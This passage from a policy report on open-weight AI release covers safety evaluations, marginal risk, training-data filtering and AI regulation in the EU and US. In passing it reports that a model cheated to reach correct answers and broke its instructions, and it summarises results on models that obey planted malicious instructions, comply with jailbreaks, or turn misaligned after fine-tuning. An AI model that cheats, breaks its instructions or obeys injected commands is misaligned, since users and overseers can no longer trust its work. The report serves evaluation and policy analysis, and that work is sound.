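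Size only partly limits who can run such models. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* puts K3's files at 1.5 terabytes, so mainly organisations with a lot of hardware can run it themselves. Everyone else can rent access from a hosting company. Those hosts could watch for misuse, but a determined attacker with money could avoid them.

### What outsiders gain

Independent researchers often cannot test closed models properly. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies' terms of service discourage safety research, because researchers who probe a model for dangerous behaviour risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. Researchers who download an open model do not face that risk.

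At least five outside groups published tests of GLM-5.3 within about nine weeks of its weights' release. CAISI reported on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September. Japan's AI safety institute found on 30 October that the model was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model succeeded in some multistage attacks and broke its instructions in separate tests.

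The fifth group, from the research organisation Epoch AI, studied the delay between a software maker publishing a security fix and users receiving it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, found that GLM-5.3 could exploit this delay to compromise six recent releases of the Firefox browser, using about $1,000 of computing power. Closed developers build safeguards to block this kind of work, so an independent group would have struggled to run the experiment on a closed model without special permission. The result supports both sides of the argument, because Mozilla, which makes Firefox, can now see how urgent it is to shorten the delay, but criminals can download the same model.

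Results from open models are also easier to repeat. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that models they trained to write insecure code began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect appeared in OpenAI's closed GPT-4o and, more weakly, in an open model from Alibaba. Other researchers could then reproduce it in small open models and study what had changed inside them.

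Public weights also help an auditor separate a model from the software around it. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the company's filter active, and on another company's service that ran the published weights without a filter. In principle, this comparison shows how much of the model's good behaviour depends on the filter. In this audit the filter's effect is harder to isolate, because the model reasoned before answering in only one of the two set-ups.

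Nobody directs this kind of review, so it can leave large gaps. All five tests of GLM-5.3 focused on hacking, which many security firms know how to measure and want to write about. Few groups can safely test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and those that can may be unable to publish the details. Publishing the weights makes such a test possible but doesn't require anyone to run it, as a government or a law could.

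### Reviews that follow release

CAISI has evaluated a series of Chinese open models, usually after their weights were already public. Its first report, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. One of the three, R1, had been available for download for eight months. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their work. When testers used a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

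The Commerce Department used the report to promote American products. In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it showed that "American AI dominates". A reviewer whose department wants its country's companies to win has a motive to examine foreign models more closely. The numbers may still be right, and because the weights are public, anyone who doubts them can run similar tests.

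CAISI has since become faster. It reports that it evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the month the model came out. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI (2026) finished its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. The assessment of GLM-5.3 came about three weeks after the release of the weights. Such reports can help companies choose a model and governments prepare their defences, but three weeks is plenty of time for a hostile user to download a copy.

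Kimi K3 is a partial exception. Moonshot offered it through its own service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The institutes gave the model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and measured how far it got toward a working attack. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. It never got as far as running code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

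They also ran K3 on the 32-step simulated network attack that UK AISI had used on GPT-5.5. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it a way in, but cautioned that their simulated network had no active defenders.

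This evaluation came early enough to inform a decision about the weights, but neither institute could make that decision. Their access was also poorer than it would have been a week later. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark. With an open model, reviewers get full access only when it is too late to prevent release.

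Z.ai came closer to making release conditional on review with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned on 14 August that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws, and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Selected security partners evaluated the model during the delay. Yet the safeguards were still weak when Anthropic tested them in September. The delay may have given those partners a head start, but it did little to make the published model safer.

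### Marginal risk

Supporters of open release want developers to judge a model by its marginal risk, the harm it adds to what attackers could already do:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm they add beyond what existing tools already allow. If existing tools let attackers succeed in 40 of every 1,000 attempts and a new open model would raise this to 50, its marginal risk is the harm from the additional ten successes, and the developer is not responsible for the other 40. They found that most earlier research on the misuse of open models had not measured marginal risk.

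OpenAI used a version of this reasoning when it published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) argues that a developer should test for changes a malicious user could feasibly make, including by fine-tuning. OpenAI's researchers therefore trained private versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that for biology, they trained the model on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

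Even these versions scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, and fell short of "High", the danger level at which OpenAI's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss-120b's level. OpenAI concluded that publication would add little, if anything, to the biological abilities of open models, and this contributed to its decision to release. Three independent groups of experts reviewed the method beforehand and recommended changes, many of which OpenAI adopted. Their review was a useful check on OpenAI's tests, but the company still made the decision to publish.

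This is a good way to test a model before open release, because OpenAI could probably do more with the weights than most attackers. But it cannot cover everything attackers may do later, since people can still download gpt-oss and combine it with better tools and training methods than OpenAI had in August 2025. A developer should therefore leave a margin between its worst test result and the level it considers unacceptable.

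Marginal risk becomes a less reliable guide as open models improve. If each new release raises attackers' success rate by a tenth, each developer can truthfully say its model added little. But after ten releases, a success rate of 40 in 1,000 would have risen to about 104 in 1,000 (40 × 1.1^10), even though every model passed the marginal-risk test. One remedy is to compare each model with the tools available on a fixed date as well as with the latest ones. This would show the total increase, but it would not settle which developer should have stopped.

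Developers who defend an open release by pointing to a stronger closed model should count only what an attacker can get from that closed model. UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards on American closed models to measure the models' full ability, but an ordinary attacker cannot switch them off. If a closed model could write an attack but its safeguards usually prevent it, an open model of equal or even lower ability can add a lot of risk.

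The argument is weakest when an open model is the first to gain a dangerous ability, and it can also be hard to tell whether a model is the first. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that alarm about GLM-5.3 might exceed the threat, citing K3's failure to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks. But GLM-5.3 was newer than K3 and better at hacking, and the later Firefox experiment tested GLM-5.3 directly.

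Publication can also reduce harm, and a fair estimate has to account for that. Z.ai says its model can help defenders find weaknesses earlier. Anthropic's partners used a restricted model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, which suggests that such tools can help defenders a great deal. Open weights offer similar help to organisations that no American company would give access to a restricted model, such as a small hospital or a volunteer software project. But these organisations may find it harder than criminals to act on what the model finds, because they have to fix many flaws while an attacker needs only one.

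### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If users can remove a model's refusals, a developer might do better to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Data filtering does this by removing material about topics such as biological weapons before training begins. Fine-tuning can easily restore an ability that the model has only learned to withhold, but someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to teach it to the model.

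For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, UK AISI and elsewhere trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics that stand in for biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models protected only by safeguards added later in training.

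The experiment also showed that filtering leaves a large gap, because a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. OpenAI's researchers let gpt-oss browse the web during their biology tests, and a real attacker could do the same. Filtering therefore removes some of the help a model can give, but the model can still explain and organise what its user finds.

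Later work has been less encouraging about data filtering. Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, examined models trained on genetic and protein data instead of ordinary text. They found that further training could quickly restore some of the knowledge that developers had tried to exclude, and that traces of it may have been present all along. Models may use related data that the filter left in to infer what it removed.

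In October 2026, Moonshot tried filtering on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of the 2.8-trillion-parameter K3 with much more training. During that training, the model kept getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks in its later training. Moonshot removed both for the open release but kept ordinary coding tasks.

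Moonshot measured how much it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills with its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to produce a working attack. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent. K3 had solved 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

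The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over K3. The effect was much smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, probably because hacking depends less on rare facts. Training a model on how programs work also trains it on much of how they fail, and a company that sells a coding model cannot filter out programming. Moonshot's approach might do more to reduce the risk from biological weapons, where more of the danger comes from specialised knowledge.

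Moonshot said it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been publicly available for at least three months. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 per cent on the same test, so on this measure K3.1 Pro added little to what attackers could already download. Outsiders have been able to test the released version since Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, but they cannot repeat the comparison without the unfiltered version, which Moonshot sensibly withheld.

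### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models soon match closed ones, a safety review that can block only closed models delays the spread of a dangerous ability but doesn't prevent it. The length of the delay depends on how far open models lag behind.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far an open model lagged behind closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched its score on a broad index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and it grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

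Other groups have used different tests. Epoch AI averages results from many benchmarks, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Alexander Barry, covers only hacking. UK AISI ran its own hacking tests on GLM-5.2 in the summer. Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking, coding, science, reasoning and mathematics.

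| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General | Best at each date | 4 months on average |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Signal and Syntax, May 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

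The shorter figures may understate how far open models lag, because developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. However, UK AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in 2025.

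The lag also starts before a company releases a closed model. METR's autumn assessment found that Anthropic's best internal model was roughly two months ahead of its public ones. If that is typical, a company's models may have a capability for about five months before an open model matches it, and the public knows about it for only the last three.

A mandatory review of closed models could shorten their public lead over open ones. Suppose a law delays each closed model's release by 30 days. If open developers work independently, their models arrive on schedule, and a 93-day lead shrinks to 63 days. If they learn mainly by training on a closed model's answers, they can't start until it is released, so the lead stays at 93 days and the open model also arrives 30 days later. Open developers probably do some of both.

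A gate on closed models therefore means that, for a few months, fewer people have a new ability and those who have it face safeguards. The delay helps if defenders use the time. UK AISI warned in July that defenders had only "a short window to prepare" (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Software companies can fix many flaws in six months, but governments are unlikely to rebuild their defences against pandemics that quickly. To prevent the ability from spreading at all, the gate would have to cover open developers too.

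### How the law treats open models

Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives open models a limited exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes its weights and basic information about it, need not prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk. The provider then has the same duties as a closed developer, and if it has signed the safety chapter of the EU's code, it must normally have outsiders test the model before publication.

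Some open-weight models would not qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require payment for use or restrict use based on the number of users. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, because its licence requires companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year to negotiate a separate agreement.

The compute threshold is a bigger loophole for open models than the exemption. K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so training it takes much less compute than its 2.8 trillion parameters suggest. A developer could therefore build a very capable model with too little compute to trigger the extra duties, as with a distilled model, unless the Commission designates it. If the Commission ordered a dangerous open model off the market, websites in Europe would have to stop offering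 it, but people would keep the copies they had.

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source exports. This is reasonable for an export rule, because requiring a licence for something anyone can download would achieve nothing. As a safety rule it would be backwards, because it would apply the lightest checks to releases that no one can undo. The government could still require a test before publication as a condition of the simplified licence, but this is unlikely because the licensing system is meant to be quick.

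American export rules have long excluded most technology that its owner has published. The Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's models in June, but this would be much harder to do with a model whose weights were already public. A developer could publish its weights to escape that kind of pressure, although there is no evidence that any company has done so for this reason. Congress could close the gap, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer and decided against it.

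### Evidence that would separate the two sides

The most useful experiment would measure marginal risk directly. Researchers could give people a harmless substitute for a dangerous task and randomly assign them to use the new open model, the best existing open model, a closed model with its safeguards on, or an ordinary search engine. If the group with the new model did no better than the others, the case for publishing it would be strong. Researchers would have to run the experiment before release, on a version tuned for misuse as OpenAI's was, because the result could not change the decision to publish afterwards.

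Records of real attacks would be of limited help in comparing the safety of open and closed models. A closed developer can search its logs and report how often criminals used its model, but nobody keeps such logs for an open model. A simple count would therefore make open models look safer than they are. Investigators would need to know which model an attacker used and whether another would have worked as well, and often they will not.

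The benefits of openness are easier to check. Researchers could list the serious faults that independent groups found in open models, then record which ones the developer and government testers had missed and whether anyone acted on them. A long list of faults that led to safer successors or better defences would support the claim that publication widens review. If most of the findings only repeated what those testers already knew, the extra scrutiny would do little to make up for losing the power to withdraw the model.

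Moonshot could help settle the question of filtering by giving UK AISI or CAISI private access to both versions of K3.1 Pro. The testers could retrain each one and measure how much time and money it takes to make the filtered version match the other. If that cost a few thousand dollars, filtering would deter only careless attackers. If it cost millions, a developer could publish a filtered model with much more confidence, at least until a rival published an unfiltered one.

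## Do developers move to places with weaker rules?

A developer could also avoid review through regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how it operates so that weaker rules apply. Developers have often delayed products in Europe, but there is no well-documented case of a frontier developer relocating to avoid safety testing. One likely reason is that moving an office seldom changes which rules apply.

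People use "move" for four choices: where a company incorporates, where it trains its models, where it offers them, and which voluntary codes it signs. Only the last two do much to change the review a model gets.

### What each choice changes

Incorporating abroad does the least to help a developer avoid review. Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies according to the market a company serves, so the Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic even though both are American. California's SB 53 covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a large enough model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law is not limited to developers based in California, and the state will probably apply it to companies that sell AI products there, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra.

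A company's location affects how easily a government can enforce its rules. The European Commission can put heavy pressure on a company with European offices, customers and revenue. It has much less leverage over a developer in Beijing that publishes model weights for anyone to download and earns almost nothing in Europe, even if the same duties apply to both.

Training a model abroad makes little difference to safety duties either, but it may matter more for copyright. According to the European Commission's *Recital 106*, a provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law wherever it trained the model. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) explains that the recital is meant to stop providers from avoiding EU copyright rules by training elsewhere. But a recital only helps to interpret a law, and lawyers still dispute whether EU copyright law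 applies to training in other countries. A company that trains abroad may therefore be avoiding lawsuits from publishers rather than safety tests.

A company that withholds a model from Europe avoids most of the EU's duties but loses its European customers. Some companies may try to avoid the duties and keep the customers. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines "avoision", conduct that obeys the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. For example, a recruitment firm could run its AI in the United States, have an American employee read the output, and send only her decision to a client in France. The firm could then argue that nobody in the EU had used the AI's output. The AI Act's drafters anticipated part of this problem and extended the law to foreign companies whose AI output is intended for use in the EU. The method would not work for a chatbot,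 because no company could put an employee between the model and each of its users.

Yew and colleagues found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act so far, so they relied on examples from other industries. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that the rules did not cover. This example shows what companies might do, but it is weak evidence about AI developers.

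Refusing to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice doesn't change a developer's legal obligations, but it can affect how much outside testing a model gets, because the call for independent evaluators is in the Code and not in the AI Act.

### Meta and xAI

Meta refused to sign any of the code in July 2025. The company said the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path" (Kroet, 2025). Meta also objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond what the Act required. The first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

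xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers outside testing. It rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright. Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* quotes the company as calling the code's copyright provisions "an over-reach". xAI's partial signature is therefore a poor example of avoiding safety review, since the company accepted that part and refused the rest.

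Neither company appears to have changed its position. In September 2026, the list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* did not include Meta and showed xAI under the safety chapter only. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on it either. TechInformed noted in 2025 that no Chinese company had signed. The absence of Chinese companies may be a bigger gap than Meta's refusal, because they publish the most capable open models.

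Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. Meta, which refused to sign, must show the Commission some other way of meeting its duties, which could include outside testing. It has accepted outside checks elsewhere, in METR's pilot assessment and the White House accord, but its refusal shows that it did not want to be held to this particular code. Its models may get less testing as a result, depending on what it has offered the Commission, which is not public.

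### Race to the bottom, or to Brussels?

In a race to the bottom, one government weakens its rules to attract companies, and others weaken theirs to keep up. This can happen if companies can move cheaply, if moving frees them from the rules, and if the rules cost them enough to outweigh their other reasons for staying. Governments must also believe that hosting the companies is worth the added risk.

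American company law meets the first two conditions. A business can choose Delaware's rules on shareholders and directors by filing papers there, without moving any employees. Rules on AI testing mostly don't work this way, because a developer that leaves Paris for Dubai still has to follow EU law if it sells to people in Paris. Moving a research laboratory is also expensive, since the company could lose staff who don't want to go. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, or add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. A frontier developer probably cares more about delay, and launching late in one market is a cheaper way to limit it than moving.

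The opposite prediction is that strict rules spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's limits on car emissions. Carmakers that had redesigned their cars for California had less reason to oppose the same limits elsewhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar effect in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies that want to sell in the EU often follow its rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that these companies then lobby other governments to adopt the strict rules, because the cost of compliance becomes a barrier to their competitors.

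Bradford's theory has five conditions, and AI meets some of them better than others. The EU has a large market and has been willing to write strict rules. Those rules protect consumers, who cannot move as easily as capital can. The theory also requires the regulator to have the expertise to enforce its rules, and it is less clear that the EU does. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An open letter summarised by Uuk complains that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check claims about training compute and test results.

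The last condition is that companies find it impractical or too expensive to treat markets differently. A company will apply a strict rule everywhere only if

cost of treating markets separately > cost of applying the rule outside the strict market

Suppose the EU requires 30 days of testing before launch, and a new model would earn $10 million a day worldwide, including $2 million in Europe. Waiting everywhere would cost $300 million, while waiting only in Europe would cost $60 million. Launching elsewhere first would save the company $240 million, far more than it would cost to block European users for a month. So the Brussels effect should be weak for rules about *when* a company may launch.

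European testing should have a stronger effect on other countries when it finds problems. If testers discover that a model helps people make weapons and the company retrains it, the company has little reason to maintain the unsafe version for other countries. If the company launches everywhere on the same day, testing done for Europe also comes before the American launch. How far European testing protects everyone else therefore depends largely on whether companies launch everywhere at the same time.

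Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model these choices as a game that starts with a government deciding whether to regulate. If it does, companies comply or evade, the government enforces the rule or tolerates the evasion, and companies may then withdraw from the market. Countries also watch one another, so the result in one affects the rules in the next. Their full article, *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025), argues that governments have to balance the risk of arbitrage against the risk of fragmentation. If they tolerate differences between their rules, companies can exploit them, but if each country insists on its own version of every product, everyone loses economies of scale.

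Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect is unlikely for AI in the short to medium term, because governments treat the technology as a matter of national power. They expect countries to keep separate rules on subjects such as computing power and training data, while cooperating where it benefits them. They wrote before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models. Part of their evidence was that Meta and Apple had delayed AI products in Europe, but most of those delays had little to do with safety testing.

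### What developers have kept out of Europe

The best data comes from GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. In the EU, 11 per cent of these releases arrived later than in the United States or not at all, compared with 7 per cent in Britain. Those percentages equal roughly 41 and 26 releases, so the dataset's total of 68 delays and non-releases appears to count the two markets separately. Meta had the highest rate, at about 26 per cent in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

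GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially the rules on training models with personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of the delays. Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced them more aggressively and were slower to explain how they applied to language models. This suggests that uncertainty and enforcement matter as much as the text of a law.

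The developers' own explanations mostly fit this pattern:

- Meta held back upgrades to its Llama-based AI product in June 2024. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) notes that the company cited data protection and scrutiny from the Irish regulator.
- Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features the same month because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, according to DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024).
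- OpenAI launched ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode in Britain before the EU. Commentators suggested that data protection or the AI Act's limits on inferring emotions might be responsible, but OpenAI released the feature across the EU that October.

Apple has since delayed an AI version of its assistant Siri in a dispute over equal access for rival assistants, according to AI CERTs' *European AI Regulation Forces Apple to Delay Siri AI Launch*. This dispute, too, is about competition. A company that withholds a product so it doesn't have to open its phones to rivals may also avoid a safety review, but the review is unlikely to be why it withheld the product.

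A developer can delay one way of using a model without delaying others. Europeans waited 71 days for the Claude 3 Opus web app, while the model ranked highest on a broad index of ability. But European programmers could use the model on the same day as Americans through Anthropic's API, which connects it to other companies' software. Under today's AI Act, a developer that held back only the app would still have to assess the model, because offering API access also puts it on the market.

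Companies may also exaggerate their difficulties. Experts told Euronews (2024) that withholding products could be a way to pressure European policymakers. A delay costs a company some sales but gives its lobbyists an example to cite. This motive is hard to distinguish from real legal uncertainty because the company would give the same public explanation in either case.

Delays have become less common. GovAI found none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026, although some models went only to selected organisations. It suggested that American national security policy might now limit European access more than European regulation does. CEPA, a think tank that studies transatlantic policy, had expected most companies to accept EU rules because the market was "too lucrative to ignore", and the recent figures support this.

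However, GovAI's data ends before the Commission could enforce the model rules. A later case is Meta's Muse, an AI agent that can work across a user's connected accounts, which Meta launched in September. It had reached Britain by 24 November, when the data protection regulator, the ICO, published its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026). It reached the EU on 7 December, according to GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026). In Britain, Meta agreed to a voluntary scheme for monitoring and reporting to the ICO. European users can decide separately what Muse may read and whether Meta may train on their conversations. These details suggest that the main issue was privacy rather than safety testing, though they do not prove why the EU came last. Meta still entered the EU market without signing the code.

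### Threats to leave, and companies that left

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later signed the whole Code of Practice.

Other warnings are predictions about companies in general. *Antitrust at a Crossroads*, by the technology industry association ACT, says that "capital and talent will migrate" if the United States copies European competition rules. The United Nations University argues that differing national rules encourage arbitrage when developers find one country's safety audits too burdensome. Both predictions are plausible, but neither is evidence that a company has moved.

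The Chinese start-up behind the AI agent Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, after the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and the US Treasury had asked about the deal. Chinese companies also have trouble buying advanced chips and using some American models, including the Claude models that Manus relied on. Meta agreed to buy the company in December 2025, and China's commerce ministry then said it would examine whether the sale complied with export controls.

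Money, technology and customers therefore gave Manus strong reasons to leave China that had nothing to do with safety testing. It also built its agent on other companies' models, so rules on training frontier models would barely have affected it. The move was regulatory arbitrage, but the rules involved governed trade and investment between rival powers.

Building a data centre abroad should count as an attempt to avoid review only if there is evidence that the developer expected weaker testing rules to apply and that this affected its choice. OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi in 2025, but the Gulf states can offer cheap energy, land and government money, which are other possible reasons to build there. If OpenAI offered a model trained there in Europe, it would face the same EU duties as one trained in Texas.

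### Sandboxes and waivers

A government can relax its rules for selected companies through a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision, usually for a limited time. The AI Act requires member states to provide sandboxes and protects participants from some fines if they follow the regulator's guidance in good faith.

*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns of "sandbox arbitrage", in which companies choose the country whose sandbox seems least strict. The risk is real because a company can apply in one member state and then sell its product across the EU. But officials can usually examine a product more closely in a sandbox than they otherwise could. Sandbox arbitrage also matters mainly for AI products in areas such as hiring and medicine, because the Commission, not the member states, supervises frontier models.

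The proposed SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would go further. American companies could apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations that impede their AI products, and could renew them for up to ten years in total. Applicants would have to describe the risks and how they would reduce them. The waivers would not currently exempt any frontier developer from outside testing, because no federal rule requires it. If an agency later introduced such a rule, developers could use a waiver to avoid it, so Congress would need to exclude safety testing from the scheme.

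### Did companies make the EU soften its rules?

Governments may weaken rules because they fear that companies will leave, even if none does. The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, is the clearest recent case of a government delaying its own rules. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These are 16 months and a year later than the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027.

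In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause that month, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose report on Europe's economy had shaped the Commission's plans, had also urged a delay.

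Even if nobody had lobbied for a delay, some delay could be justified on practical grounds. Companies were supposed to rely on technical standards to show that their high-risk systems complied, and the standards bodies were far behind schedule. Without the standards, many companies would have had to guess what the law required.

The companies did not get a delay to the rules for general-purpose models. Those rules, and the Commission's power to enforce them, took effect on schedule. If industry pressure alone had been enough, the EU would probably have paused these rules too. Lobbying most likely helped turn a problem with standards into a long, formal postponement, but the evidence does not show how much of the delay it caused. In any case, the Omnibus did not postpone the rules that lead to outside testing of frontier models.

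Pressure can also come from other governments. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) noted that Britain's commitments on AI had not included stronger legislation, and suspected a "Washington effect". The EU is trying to reduce the differences between countries' AI rules. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that it renewed its push for a global AI agreement after the November midterm elections in the United States. An agreement that covered the main markets would leave developers with far fewer places with weaker rules to move to.

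### How to detect more moves

GovAI's dataset could become a good test of the AI Act if researchers extended it past August 2026 and added xAI, the Chinese developers and smaller companies. Britain would make a useful comparison, because it has similar data protection law but no AI Act:

effect of enforcement ≈ (change in EU delays) − (change in UK delays)

If the share of releases that came late or not at all rose from 5 to 12 per cent in the EU and from 4 to 6 per cent in Britain, the estimated effect of the EU's rules would be five percentage points. That estimate would be too low if companies held products back from both markets because of those rules, and too high if European data protection regulators became stricter at the same time.

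*Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) uses a similar approach to study companies that sell digital tokens. It looks for a sudden shift in where they held their sales after American regulators signalled tougher enforcement in July 2017. These sales were easy to move because anyone with an internet connection could take part. AI laboratories are harder to move, so researchers should first look for smaller changes, such as where a company launches a model, which subsidiary offers it and where the company employs its evaluation staff.

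Investigators cannot determine a company's motive from dates and addresses alone. They would need the documents in which it compared launch plans, including its estimates of testing costs in each market. The Commission can demand information from developers that sell in the EU, but it will learn much less about a company that decided not to sell there.

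## Does overriding state AI laws remove review or replace it?

A developer that stays in the United States can still escape a state's rules if Congress overrides them. No federal attempt to do so since 2025 has succeeded. The proposals differ widely in how they would affect outside testing. In 2025, the House passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws with nothing to replace them. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would have required stricter audits than any state does.

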